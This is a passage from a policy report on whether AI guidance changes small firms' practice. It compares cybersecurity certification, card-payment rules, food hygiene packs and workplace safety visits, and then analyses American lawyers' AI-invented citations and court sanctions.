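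The contrast between accidents and pollution may be the most useful lesson for AI. Small firms have their own reasons to follow advice that protects them, even if nobody checks. A firm whose AI agent deletes its customer records suffers the loss itself, so a code that recommends backups and tight permissions has a fair chance of changing what members do if they understand the risk. Bias in hiring is more like pollution. It harms the rejected applicant, who usually never learns the reason, while the employer sees only a shorter list of candidates. Members have little reason of their own to look for such bias, so a code that only asks them to test for it will probably change very little.

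## How did cybersecurity, food and workplace safety rules reach small firms?

Specialists in other fields have had to simplify their practices for small firms. The British government did this for cybersecurity and kitchen hygiene, card companies did it for payment data, and researchers in Minnesota did it for car-repair workshops. Trade associations helped with some of this work, but firms mostly acted because a customer, bank or inspector required them to, or because someone came to the premises and helped.

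### Five controls against common attacks

Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme that the British government launched in June 2014, grew out of attacks on large organisations. In NCSC's *Cyber Essentials*, a brochure about the scheme, the official Chris Ensor recalls that government analysts had investigated several such attacks. The attackers were capable but had used ordinary techniques, and one or more of five controls would have stopped them:

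1. Firewalls block connections from the internet that the firm doesn't need.
2. Secure configuration means setting up each device safely, for example by changing default passwords and removing unused software.
3. User access control gives each person an account that opens only what the job requires.
4. Malware protection stops harmful or untrusted software from running.
5. Security update management installs fixes for known weaknesses.

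User access control is the same rule of least privilege that CSET recommends for AI agents.

Outside experts proposed many more controls. The analysts considered whether each would make a real difference against an attacker working over the internet with publicly known tools. They also recognised that every addition would make the scheme harder and more expensive to follow, and they kept the original five. CSET offered no comparable analysis of past failures for its five steps on AI.

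To get the standard Cyber Essentials certificate, a firm answers an online questionnaire, someone at board level signs it, and an outside assessor reviews it. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests a sample of the firm's systems. Both certificates last a year. IASME, the company that runs the scheme for the government, licenses about 380 certification bodies to do the assessments, and 85% of them are small businesses.

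### Why firms certify

Salesforce's web page *UK Cyber Essentials Certificate* (2025) lists the Federation of Small Businesses and the CBI, another business lobby group, among the backers of the Cyber Essentials scheme. But the government also made certification a condition of some of its contracts soon after the scheme's launch, mainly those involving personal data or certain IT products and services.

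The contracts appear to have mattered much more than the endorsements. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, asked current and former certificate holders for their main reason for first certifying. For 35% the reason was a contract requirement, and for another 17% it was a customer's requirement. A further 19% wanted to reassure customers, and 16% wanted to improve their own security. Among firms with fewer than ten staff, only 9% gave their own security as the main reason. A few respondents said a trade body had required it, but they were counted in an "other" category that made up 3% of answers.

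Firms also give a reason each time they apply, and these answers suggest that fewer were required to certify. In the year to June 2026, about 29% of applicants cited a requirement from a customer, regulator, insurer or other outsider. About 40% wanted to give customers confidence and 30% wanted to improve their security. The two sets of answers aren't directly comparable because most certificates are renewals, and a firm that first certified to win a contract may well give a different reason three years later.

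Large customers can bring many small firms into a certification scheme at once. The wealth manager St James's Place asked more than 2,800 independent businesses in its network to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus. In the Ministry of Defence's *One year of Defence Cyber Certification* (2026), the ministry's director of cyber defence, Eleanor Fairford, says she has asked all industry partners to reach the lowest level of the ministry's own scheme, which includes Cyber Essentials, by 31 December 2026.

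### How many firms hold a certificate

CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), from a cybersecurity company, sets the latest official certificate counts against official estimates of business numbers.

| Size of firm | Certificates issued, year to June 2026 | UK businesses with employees | Certificates per 100 businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 staff | 16,555 | 1,150,875 | 1.4 |
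| 10–49 | 16,237 | 220,085 | 7.4 |
| 50–249 | 9,151 | 38,435 | 23.8 |
| 250 or more | 4,302 | 8,335 | 51.6 |
| All | 46,245 | 1,417,730 | 3.3 |

The government's own total is 61,430, but it counts Plus holders twice, because every firm with a Plus certificate also has a standard one. The true shares are probably lower than the table suggests, because one organisation can hold several certificates and some certificates go to charities and public bodies, which the business numbers leave out. If we also count the roughly four million British businesses with no employees, certificates amount to less than 1% of businesses.

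Twelve years of government promotion have reached very few of the smallest firms. Among firms with fewer than ten staff, the rate rose from 1.2 to 1.4 certificates per 100 firms in the latest year. At that pace, it would take more than 30 years to reach ten per 100.

More businesses have the controls than have the certificate. Pye Tait Consulting cites the government's 2023 cybersecurity survey, in which 20% of businesses reported having controls in all five areas. Some may have learned about the controls from the scheme, but many would have had firewalls and antivirus software anyway.

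### Does Cyber Essentials prevent attacks?

Good technical evidence supports the controls. Pye Tait Consulting describes a 2015 study of 200 weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet, which found that the controls dealt with 99% of them. A 2019 study looked at 20 small and medium-sized firms and identified 137 weaknesses that affected at least one. The controls dealt fully with 69% and partly with another 29%. Both studies concern what the controls can do when a firm has them in place, and don't establish whether certification leads firms to adopt the controls or keep them working.

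For the 2024 impact evaluation of the scheme, Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never certified. Its researchers considered following firms from before certification to at least a year afterwards, which would have been a better test, but they compared the two groups instead, partly because it was quicker. They did not try to count successful attacks, because attacks can be rare and firms may conceal them. The main results are therefore opinions. For example, 82% of certificate holders were confident that the controls had improved their protection.

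Self-selection weakens these results. Firms that care about security are more likely to certify, and those that like the scheme may be more likely to answer a survey about it. The certification bodies passed on the survey link, and nobody knows how many firms received it. For the comparison group, interviewers telephoned 8,845 organisations and only 491 took part. This group reported similarly high understanding and confidence, which Pye Tait Consulting says is likely due to overconfidence.

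Certificate holders rated how fully they would have put each of the scheme's controls in place without certification, and the averages ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of ten. If they were right, certification changed little. Pye Tait Consulting plausibly suggests that they may have overestimated themselves, but that would also make their opinions about the scheme's benefits less reliable.

The strongest claim for Cyber Essentials is that organisations with its controls in place make 92% fewer claims on cyber insurance. The NCSC brochure gives this figure but doesn't explain how it was calculated. Pye Tait Consulting cites an earlier figure of 80%, based on 2022 claims, which compares certified and uncertified organisations with the same insurance policy. In December 2025 the technology minister Kanishka Narayan repeated the 92% figure in a parliamentary answer (Parallel Parliament, 2025), but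 said the government does not hold data on whether certified organisations had reported an incident in the past year.

A large difference in claims could arise even if certification prevented no attacks. Suppose careful firms make one claim a year for every 100 policies and careless firms make ten. If only careful firms certify, certified firms will make 90% fewer claims. Eligible firms also get insurance with the certificate, and some may forget they have it when they are attacked and so not claim.

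Self-selection probably doesn't explain the whole 92% gap. To do so, it would have to make certified firms less than a twelfth as likely to claim as other firms. Given the technical evidence, some of the gap may well be a real benefit, but the published figures don't show how much. The government has already funded free help with Cyber Essentials Plus for 554 small organisations. A similar programme that chose recipients at random from its applicants could show how much of the gap is due to certification.

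Some firms also seem to adopt Cyber Essentials in name only. Only 1.1% of applicants fail the standard assessment, which may mean that they prepare well or that the check is easy to pass. In ITPro's *What businesses need to know about the update to Cyber Essentials*, one security practitioner said that many certified organisations still handle software updates and administrators' access informally. A few users interviewed by Pye Tait Consulting called the scheme a "tick-box" exercise for winning contracts.

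### How card companies bind a corner shop

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) protects card numbers from theft. Five card companies, including Visa and Mastercard, set up the council that maintains it. A café that takes cards usually has no contract with Visa, but the bank that processes its payments does. The card companies' rules require the bank to make its merchants comply, so the bank or its payment provider writes the standard into the café's contract.

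Penalties pass down the same chain of contracts. If criminals steal card numbers from the café, the card companies can charge the bank, and the bank can usually recover the money from the café. Many banks and providers also charge a monthly fee to merchants that haven't filed their annual questionnaire. In a serious case, the café could lose the ability to take cards, which few cafés could survive for long.

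The card industry made the standard manageable for small firms mainly by encouraging them not to store card data. A firm that stores card numbers may have to answer more than 200 questions about its systems. A café that uses an approved terminal and stores no numbers can usually complete a much shorter form, because the terminal's supplier handles most of the security. The letting agency with 12 staff took the same approach by keeping tenant files away from its chatbot.

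A contract can bind small firms to a security standard they hardly notice. Pye Tait Consulting asked organisations which other cybersecurity schemes and standards they used. Among those without Cyber Essentials, 1% of firms with fewer than ten staff named PCI DSS, the payment card security standard, compared with 13% of large organisations. Among current and former Cyber Essentials certificate holders, the shares were 6% and 32%.

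Many very small firms don't take cards, but that is unlikely to explain a figure as low as 1%. Some owners probably don't think of a form from their bank as a cybersecurity standard, and others may leave it to their payment provider. The survey therefore doesn't measure compliance, but it suggests that many small merchants know little about the rules they have agreed to.

This matters more for habits that only the staff control, such as writing down card numbers from telephone orders, than for encryption, which the terminal performs whether or not the owner has heard of PCI DSS. A fee for not filing the questionnaire gives an owner a reason to file it, but not necessarily to check that the answers are true.

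### From factory hygiene to a kitchen diary

Hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP) is a method of preventing food poisoning that began with large manufacturers. The American food company Pillsbury developed it with NASA and the US Army around 1960 to keep astronauts' food safe. A manufacturer identifies the hazards at every stage of production and the points where it can control them. It sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature, then monitors the point and corrects any failures. It also checks that the system works and keeps records.

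Since 2006, European law has required nearly all food businesses to use procedures that follow HACCP's principles, and Britain kept the rule when it left the EU. Complying is harder for a café with 40 dishes and a menu that changes every week than for a factory that makes one kind of soup, which can write a single plan and employ someone to maintain it.

The Food Standards Agency produced a free pack for small caterers and retailers called Safer Food, Better Business. According to Hyndburn Borough Council's *Safer Food Better Business (SFBB)*, the agency developed it with more than 50 local authorities and with small caterers, retailers and consultants. Rushmoor Borough Council's *Safer food, better business* describes how the pack replaces formal hazard analysis with advice on cooking, cleaning, chilling, cross-contamination and management. For example, a cook can check that chicken is steaming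 hot all the way through without writing a hazard plan. Staff also use the pack's diary to confirm each day that they have followed the methods and to note anything that went wrong.

The FSA adapted the pack to different trades as well as to small firms. Bromley Council lists editions for Chinese, Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and Sri Lankan restaurants, and others for childminders and residential care homes. West Northamptonshire Council's *Safer Food Better Business (SFBB)* directs manufacturers to HACCP itself, because the pack is tailored to small caterers and retailers. ISED's AI toolkit, by contrast, gives the same advice to firms of different trades and sizes, such as a florist and a 200-person factory.

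Small caterers have a strong reason to use the pack. Bromley Council warns that a food business without written records may face prosecution, and council inspectors visit to check. The Food Standards Agency's *Small and Micro FBO Tracking Survey Wave 4* covered 556 food businesses with fewer than 50 staff, interviewed by telephone in late 2023. Inspectors had visited 56% of them in the past year, and 30% had received advice or training on food regulations. Nearly all had heard of the agency. By comparison, only 13% of small British firms in 2026 had heard of the National Cyber Security Centre's free guide for small businesses.

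In the same survey, 93% of the businesses gave their staff some training in food safety, and 86% agreed that the rules were easy and practical to follow. This suggests that small firms can accept a demanding system once someone has explained it in practical terms. But the owners were answering a survey for their own regulator, and the results don't show how much was due to the pack and how much to the law and the inspectors.

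A firm can also adopt the diary only symbolically, because a cook can sign a whole week's pages on Friday afternoon. An inspector might notice if the diary is in order but the fridge is warm. Nobody makes a similar visit to check whether a firm follows its AI policy. Trade associations have written their own food hygiene guides, some legally recognised, but the regulator produced Safer Food, Better Business.

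### Visits to small workshops

Researchers have measured changes more directly in workplace safety. In *The Collision Auto Repair Safety Study (CARSS)*, Parker, Bejan and colleagues (2015) worked with 45 collision repair shops around Minneapolis and Saint Paul, which had seven employees on average. Workplace hazard specialists checked each shop against 92 questions, such as whether painters had suitable respirators and whether the emergency exits were unlocked.

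Each owner then chose at least 30% of the faults to fix within a year. The researchers visited again to agree dates, returned after three months and got in touch every quarter. They also supplied free online training, template policies and respirator fit tests. After a year, they repeated the full check.

| Items in place | At the start | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 54% | 71% |
| Written safety documents and records | 13% | 56% |
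| Personal protective equipment | 70% | 84% |
| Building and machinery | 70% | 76% |

The paperwork improved far more than the premises, but the category for documents and records also covers whether workers had received training and fit tests. The share of shops with recent respirator training rose from 9% to 73%, and the share with recent fit tests rose from 9% to 66%. These gains were more than symbolic, because a respirator that fits protects a painter's lungs.

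Owners made less progress where repairs were expensive or would have stopped work, as with the paint booth. But cost doesn't explain everything. Moving boxes away from an emergency exit costs nothing, yet the share of shops with unobstructed exits fell from 82% to 73%. That change could be due to chance.

Owners also overestimated their progress, reporting that they had completed 71% of the improvements they had chosen when the researchers found 61%. The gap was fairly modest, but these owners knew that someone would check. An association that asks its members about their use of AI without visiting them afterwards should probably expect a larger gap.

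The study had no control group because Parker and colleagues considered it unethical to find serious hazards in a shop and not tell the owner. Shops that joined late had similar starting scores to shops that joined early, which makes it less likely that the whole trade was improving anyway. Still, owners who agreed to take part may have been more ready to change than those who refused.

The improvements mostly lasted. *A Randomized Intervention in Collision Repair Shops* (Parker and Brosseau, 2014) reports that 33 of the shops allowed another check two years after the first. Their average score was 73%, the same as a year earlier, although respiratory protection had slipped from 81% to 75%. During the second year, the researchers sent only reminder postcards, which are more like an association's newsletter than the visits were. The postcards had no effect on whether owners asked for help.

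The local trade association, the Alliance of Automotive Service Providers of Minnesota, advised the researchers on what its members needed and helped them find shops. The researchers first chose shops at random from a list of 273, but this took so long that they turned to the association's members and to referrals from owners and suppliers. Of the 45 shops, 31 belonged to the association at the start. Membership made no significant difference to how much a shop improved, though a study of this size could miss a small effect.

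### Other tests of visits and advice

Insurers have delivered a similar programme on a larger scale. *Findings From the National Machine Guarding Program* (Parker, Yamin and colleagues, 2016) describes how researchers trained safety consultants from two insurance companies, who worked for a year with 160 metalworking firms of 3 to 150 employees. The average score for machine safety rose from 73% to 79%, and the score for procedures that keep a machine switched off during repairs rose from 8% to 33%.

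Among firms that had no safety committee at the start, those that set one up improved their safety management by 24 points, compared with 9 for those that didn't. Firms willing to set up a committee may already have been keener on safety. This study had no control group either. The programme also depended on firms' commercial relationship with an insurer, and 37 of the 61 firms that dropped out left because they had changed insurer.

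Another safety project, in very small metalworking firms, shows why the missing control groups matter. Working conditions improved during the project, but firms that had met its advisers did no better than firms that hadn't, according to *The Impact of Enforcement Capabilities on the Effectiveness of Public Assessment*, a study of olive-oil mills in Spain that cites the project. Anyone who looked only at the firms that met the advisers could have credited the meetings with the improvement.

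In a recent trial, researchers avoided this problem by choosing at random which shops received help first. *Community health worker intervention to reduce worker exposure to volatile organic compounds* (Gutenkunst, Lothrop and colleagues, 2026) covered 38 car-repair shops and 46 beauty shops in Tucson, Arizona, none with more than 25 employees. Volatile organic compounds are vapours from products such as solvents and hair sprays, and some are harmful. Local health workers visited each shop, suggested ways to reduce the vapours and provided up to $300 for equipment such as air purifiers and bins with lids. The researchers measured the air before and after.

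Vapour levels fell by an estimated 27% in the beauty shops and rose by 28% in the car-repair shops, but neither change was statistically significant. The plausible range for beauty shops was from a fall of 55% to a rise of 19%. The trial had fewer shops than the 60 of each kind the researchers had wanted, so it could have missed a useful improvement. All the shops had already received written advice, so the trial tested what visits and money added to it.

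The Tucson result is less encouraging than the Minnesota one, perhaps partly because the researchers measured different things. The Minnesota researchers used a checklist to record whether precautions were in place, while the Tucson researchers monitored what workers were exposed to. In the beauty shops, 87% of the checks found too little ventilation, so a shop could install an air purifier and still have poor air. Similarly, a firm can adopt every item on an AI checklist and still send customers wrong answers.

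### How much did associations contribute?

| Case | What small firms received | Who delivered it | What made firms act | What researchers measured | Associations' part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Essentials | Five controls and a questionnaire | Licensed certification bodies | Contracts and customers' expectations | Opinions and insurance claims | Endorsement |
| Card payments | A short form for firms that store no card numbers | Banks and payment providers | Contracts, fees and the threat of losing card payments | Which standards firms said they used | None in the chain of contracts |
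| Safer Food, Better Business | Simple methods and a daily diary | The FSA and local councils | Law and inspectors | Inspections, training and opinions | Little visible part, though small caterers helped to develop the pack |
| Minnesota repair shops | A checklist, templates and free training | Visiting researchers | Personal help and regular follow-up | Specialists' scores before and after | Recruitment and advice on content |

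Industry associations played only a small part in spreading the rules and standards in these four cases. Their endorsement of Cyber Essentials may have made it more respectable, but few firms named a trade body as the reason they certified. Banks spread the payment card standard through contracts, and inspectors enforced food hygiene law. The Minnesota association made the clearest contribution, because it helped the researchers reach owners who might otherwise have ignored them. Once the visits began, members and non-members improved by similar amounts.

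Such help with access is useful because many small owners distrust strangers who offer advice. Researchers in Minnesota had the time and funding to try recruiting without the association, but they gave up. An association could similarly help a government agency or a university reach letting agencies to test AI guidance. It could also supply trade knowledge, as small caterers did for the FSA, so that the guidance covered the software and records that letting agents use.

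Contracts and visits have different weaknesses. The card standard binds almost every shop that accepts cards, but its short form may change little beyond what the terminal already does. The Minnesota visits led to training and fit tests that owners had neglected for years, but in only 45 shops. Food inspectors reach many businesses and see inside their kitchens, but this requires a law and a large public workforce. Responsible Care began without binding contracts, visits or government inspections, and it did not reduce pollution.

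An association could visit its members itself, but few have enough staff. The Minnesota researchers visited each shop four times in the first year. At that rate, an association with 2,000 members would have to make 8,000 visits. One employee making two visits a day for 220 days could make 440, so the association would need about 18 people for visits alone. Most associations have no more than ten staff.

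One-to-one advice may be cheaper to deliver on AI than on paint booths, because an adviser can go through a chatbot's settings with the owner on a shared screen. In the insurers' programme, consultants sometimes replaced one of the visits with a telephone call. None of these studies tested whether calls alone would work, but a medium-sized association could afford to try. A 45-minute call to each of 2,000 members would take 1,500 hours, or about one person's working year.

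## Has AI advice changed what small firms do, or only what they write down?

The American legal profession offers the best evidence on whether advice about AI changes what small firms do. Professional bodies warned lawyers early, and many of those lawyers work alone or in small practices. A lawyer's citation of a case that AI invented stays in the court's files, whereas a florist's chatbot can misquote a price without leaving any public record. Opposing lawyers are also paid to find mistakes in briefs.

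### What the American Bar Association asked of lawyers

The American Bar Association (ABA) published Formal Opinion 512 on 29 July 2024, thirteen months after the fine in *Mata v. Avianca*. The opinion applies lawyers' existing ethical duties to generative AI:

- A lawyer must have a reasonable understanding of what an AI tool can and cannot do.
- A lawyer must check the tool's output, including every citation in a court filing, and correct any false statement made to the court.
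- Before entering a client's confidential information into a tool that learns from its inputs, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent. A standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough.
- Managers must set clear policies on AI, and supervisors must make sure that staff are trained.
- A lawyer who bills by the hour can charge only for the time actually spent, however long the work would have taken without AI.

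A lawyer who works alone can do most of this, though a written policy matters little when only its author will follow it. How much to check is harder to decide. Under the opinion, that depends on "the GAI tool and the specific task", as Vaquill AI (2026), which sells legal data, notes in a guide to court cases about AI errors.

The ABA can only advise, but some bodies that license lawyers gave similar advice. Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* lists guidance from bar regulators in California, Florida, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania. 2Civility's *Breaking Down the ABA’s Guidance on Using Generative AI in Legal Practice* adds Kentucky, Michigan, Missouri and the District of Columbia.

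### What courts do when the advice fails

In federal civil cases, courts can punish lawyers under Rule 11, which long predates ChatGPT and requires whoever signs a filing to make reasonable enquiries first. A lawyer who has never heard of the ABA's opinion can therefore still be fined.

Court sanctions are also evidence only of whether lawyers follow the advice on checking what AI writes. A lawyer who pastes a client's medical records into a free chatbot ignores the ABA's advice on confidentiality, but court records won't show it.

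The main source on these cases is a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher. It lists court decisions worldwide that deal with AI-invented material, such as fake cases and false quotations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), an article in the ABA's magazine, gives the latest count as 2,334. A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

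When Vaquill AI analysed Charlotin's data on 12 October, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases were American. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of those and lawyers for 587. Of the lawyers' cases, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 a payment. The median payment was $3,000, and payments include opponents' legal fees as well as fines.

Some penalties are much heavier. Those in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, totalled $110,204. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge removed a California lawyer from a case and ordered payment of up to $10,000 in costs. A one-person practice would probably survive a $3,000 payment but could close if its lawyer were suspended.

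Even a direct warning doesn't always change what a lawyer does. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes an appeal in which a lawyer's opening brief cited six cases that did not exist. After the other side pointed this out, the lawyer filed papers with more invented cases, bringing the total to 23 fake citations. The lawyer knew about the problem by then, so further general advice would hardly have helped.

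### Do small practices make more of these errors?

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (October 2025), Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn used Charlotin's database to find out which lawyers were submitting these filings. Pfefferkorn took the American cases up to 7 October that involved a lawyer or paralegal and identified the firms from the court orders. The 114 cases involved 129 firms, including two government offices. Of the 129, 65 (50.4%) were solo practices and 51 (39.5%) had 2 to 25 lawyers.

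Together, these practices made up 90% of the sample. To tell whether they are overrepresented, we need to know what share of all American lawyers work in them.

The most complete national figures are for 2005. *The Lawyer Statistical Report*, by Carson and Park, counted nearly 691,000 lawyers in private practice that year. More recent figures exist for some states, including Illinois (Sherman, 2024, in the state's bar journal), Colorado (Colorado Legal Regulation, the state regulator) and Massachusetts (NORC's *Massachusetts Lawyer Census*).

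| Group | Solo | Small firms | Solo and small together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms in Pfefferkorn's sample | 50% | 40% (2–25 lawyers) | 90% |
| US private practice, 2005 | 49% | 25% (2–20) | 74% |
| Massachusetts, 2020–21, including lawyers outside law firms | 27% | 38% (2–20) | 65% |
| Colorado | 29% | 27% (2–10) | 57% |
| Illinois private practice, 2023 | 25% | 24% (2–10) | 49% |

Small practices are therefore over-represented, though by less than the 90% suggests. The share of solo lawyers in the sample is about the same as their 2005 share of the profession, but 1.7 to 2 times their share in the three states. The state figures are probably the better guide because solo practice has become less common since 2005.

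Pfefferkorn counted firms, while the other figures are based on counts of lawyers. Comparing firms with firms would give the opposite result for solo lawyers, who made up about 88% of American practices in 2005. But the number of lawyers is a fairer measure of how many chances each group has to make a mistake, because a firm with 1,000 lawyers files far more briefs than a lawyer working alone.

Even a fair comparison with large firms can't show that small practices ignored the advice, because the firms differ in other ways. Many lawyers at large firms negotiate deals and never file a brief. Large firms also have research subscriptions that some solo lawyers can't afford, and junior staff to check citations. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads and too little support in small practices. A solo lawyer might have read the ABA's whole opinion and still have nobody to check a brief.

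Specialist tools don't remove the need for checking. Of the 34 cases in Pfefferkorn's sample that identified a tool, 18 involved ChatGPT, but six involved AI tools from Westlaw and three involved tools from Lexis. Westlaw and Lexis are the two main legal research services. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in specialist legal research tools. Those products have probably improved since, but a small practice that bans only ChatGPT can still get errors from them.

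### Why more cases don't prove that the advice failed

Nearly all the American cases came after the ABA's advice. Vaquill AI counted 4 entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, calls the trend "troubling" and thinks it shows something about the profession that lawyers don't want to admit.

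But the number of recorded cases depends on three things:

recorded cases = filings written with AI × share with invented material × share that courts notice and report

Advice on checking is meant to reduce the share of AI-assisted filings that cite an invented case. Suppose lawyers wrote 10,000 filings with AI one year, 1% cited an invented case, and courts noticed a tenth of those. The database would gain 10 entries. If lawyers later wrote 200,000 filings with AI in a year, 0.5% cited an invented case, and courts noticed a quarter of those, it would gain 250. The number of new entries would have risen 25-fold even though the share of filings with an invented case had halved.

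A Law360 Pulse survey found that 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Summer associates are students and mostly work at larger firms, so the figures for solo lawyers may be lower. The Decoder reports research showing that the number of documents and other entries per case rose by 23% in federal court cases where both sides had lawyers. The rise may be partly due to AI.

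It is harder to tell how much detection has improved. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reports that the database grew from 149 to 690 cases in about six months of 2025. It argues that better detection is unlikely to explain the rise, because researchers would then also have found many more cases from 2023 and 2024.

That is a good argument against better searching of old decisions as the explanation, but it doesn't account for detection in the courtroom. If nobody checked a fake citation in 2024, there is no decision about it for a researcher to find. After *Mata*, judges and opposing lawyers had more reason to check. UNC Law Library notes that the database contains only the lawyers who were caught and whose court reported it.

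Nobody knows how many cases there would have been without the advice. All American lawyers could read the ABA's opinion from the same day, so there is no group without access to compare them with. The effect of the courts' fines and suspensions is hard to measure for the same reason. If the rise in cases proved that the advice was useless, it would also prove that the penalties were useless, because cases rose despite both.

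The number of cases is now falling. Charlotin recorded 462 worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, according to Robert. The fourth-quarter count was 117 in late November, but some of that quarter's decisions may not have reached the database yet. Charlotin mostly attributes the fall to better AI models and tools. If that is right, neither the fall nor the earlier rise is much evidence of whether the advice works.

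Some of the errors may also have become harder to see. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court observed in February that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law. Hicks describes a test in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client could have won, or relied on decisions that a higher court had set aside. Those decisions are real, so a lawyer who checks only that each one exists will miss the mistake.

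Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) compares about 955 documented cases of hallucination with roughly 40 million American court cases since January 2023, a rate of about one in 42,000. Clio sells software to law firms, and the comparison makes AI look safer than it is, because most of the 40 million cases probably involved no AI-written brief, and in many of those that did, nobody will have checked the citations.

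### Policies that don't reach the work

*Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, explains why an organisation's rules can differ from how its staff work. Organisations adopt policies, job titles and procedures partly because outsiders see them as signs of a well-run organisation. Adopting them brings in customers, funding and approval whether or not they help with the work. Where they get in the way, the organisation keeps them on paper and lets staff carry on as before. Meyer and Rowan called this "decoupling", and it is the usual explanation for symbolic adoption.

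Decoupling can happen without dishonesty. An owner may download an AI policy because a client asked for one, intend to train the staff, and then be too busy to do it. Meyer and Rowan also noted that organisations protect decoupling by avoiding close inspection. Clients who receive the policy rarely ask to see how the bookkeeper uses a chatbot.

A policy can fail even when a firm intends it to be followed, as happened at the law firm Butler Snow, one of the few larger firms in Pfefferkorn's sample. The firm had warned its lawyers about AI and required approval before they used it for legal research. A partner used ChatGPT without approval and added invented citations to filings in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a case in Alabama. In July 2025 the judge reprimanded three of the firm's lawyers and removed them from the case, but spared the firm sanctions because it had taken reasonable precautions.

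Corrections can be symbolic too. In a Delaware case, a lawyer admitted using AI to revise a brief without checking the citations, and filed a corrected version the day after opponents complained of false quotations. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the new version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of what the courts had decided. In *Couvrette*, the judge reached a similar conclusion about a lawyer who had deleted the fake cases but left the legal claims they were supposed to support.

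### Do certificates reflect daily practice?

Research on two older management standards, ISO 9001 for quality and ISO 14001 for environmental management, gives a better idea of how often what firms do differs from what they write down. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard, has the same structure but is only three years old.

In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that had adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that had not. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

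Sales could have grown without any improvement in daily work, because many large customers buy only from certified suppliers. Injuries reflect daily practice more closely, and the difference there was small. But ISO 9001 is a quality standard that wasn't designed to prevent injuries, so this is only an indirect test.

The evidence on ISO 14001 is somewhat more favourable. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,700 American facilities and found that certified ones complied better with air-pollution law. They tried to correct for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to certify. The later research on Responsible Care found no such benefit from certification.

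An average can hide large differences between certified firms. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), by Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann, examined how thoroughly certified facilities had put ISO 14001 into practice. Facilities that used the standard in their daily work had better environmental results than those that had done little beyond obtaining the certificate, but a customer who sees only the certificate cannot tell which kind a facility is.

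Customers can influence what firms do if they check more than the paperwork. Christmann and Glen Taylor surveyed certified firms in China for *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards* (2006). The firms were more likely to follow the quality standard in practice when their customers cared about it, monitored them and seemed likely to penalise failure. Few customers of a letting agency would do any of this for its AI policy.

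### Good habits without paperwork

A small firm can also follow good practice without documenting it. Two lawyers who share an office might read every case before citing it and never put client records into a chatbot, because they have always been careful. They have no AI policy, so a survey would count them as unprepared and an auditor would fail them.

At the first visit, the car-repair shops in the Minnesota study often had most of the recommended protective equipment but few of the safety documents. Judging them by their files would have made them seem far more dangerous than they were.

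The same may be true of AI. The smallest British firms are much less likely than large ones to have a written AI policy. Part of that gap reflects differences in care, but part exists because an owner who sits beside two employees can simply tell them the rules. A count of policies doesn't show how many employees follow the rules, written or spoken.

The finding that most AI users at smaller firms had no explicit permission to use it is also ambiguous. Some of those employees were probably taking risks their employer would have forbidden. Others may have worked for an owner who used the same tool and never thought to give permission.

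Written rules are still useful to a small firm. They remain in place when the careful person leaves, a new employee can read them on the first day, and they help an owner prove to a client or a judge that the firm took precautions. But an association that measures its success by template downloads would miss the firms that were already careful and count some that never opened the file.

### A study that could settle the question

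A fair test would give the same advice to some small firms earlier than others and compare their work. A state bar could do this with solo and small practices that regularly file in court. It could send a short guide, a template policy and a checklist to a randomly chosen half in January, and to the rest in July. Any difference between the two groups' work during those six months, beyond what chance would produce, should be due to these materials.

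The delay would also address the ethical objection that kept the Minnesota researchers from using a control group, because every practice would receive the package within six months and would have access to the ABA's opinion throughout.

The researchers could check every filing from both groups with a free tool from Free Law Project, the American non-profit for which Hicks writes. The tool compares the citations in a document with more than 18 million in its database and flags any it cannot find, so the researchers would not have to wait for a judge to notice a problem.

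*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) used this approach on science. It checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references in 2025 alone were to works that did not exist. Journals' and repositories' own checks had caught only a fraction of these, so a count of authors who had been caught would have missed most of the problem.

Some flagged citations would be typing errors or real cases missing from the database. Researchers could estimate how common these are by checking filings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The tool cannot tell whether a real case supports the argument, so lawyers would also need to read a random sample of the cited cases without knowing which group each filing came from.

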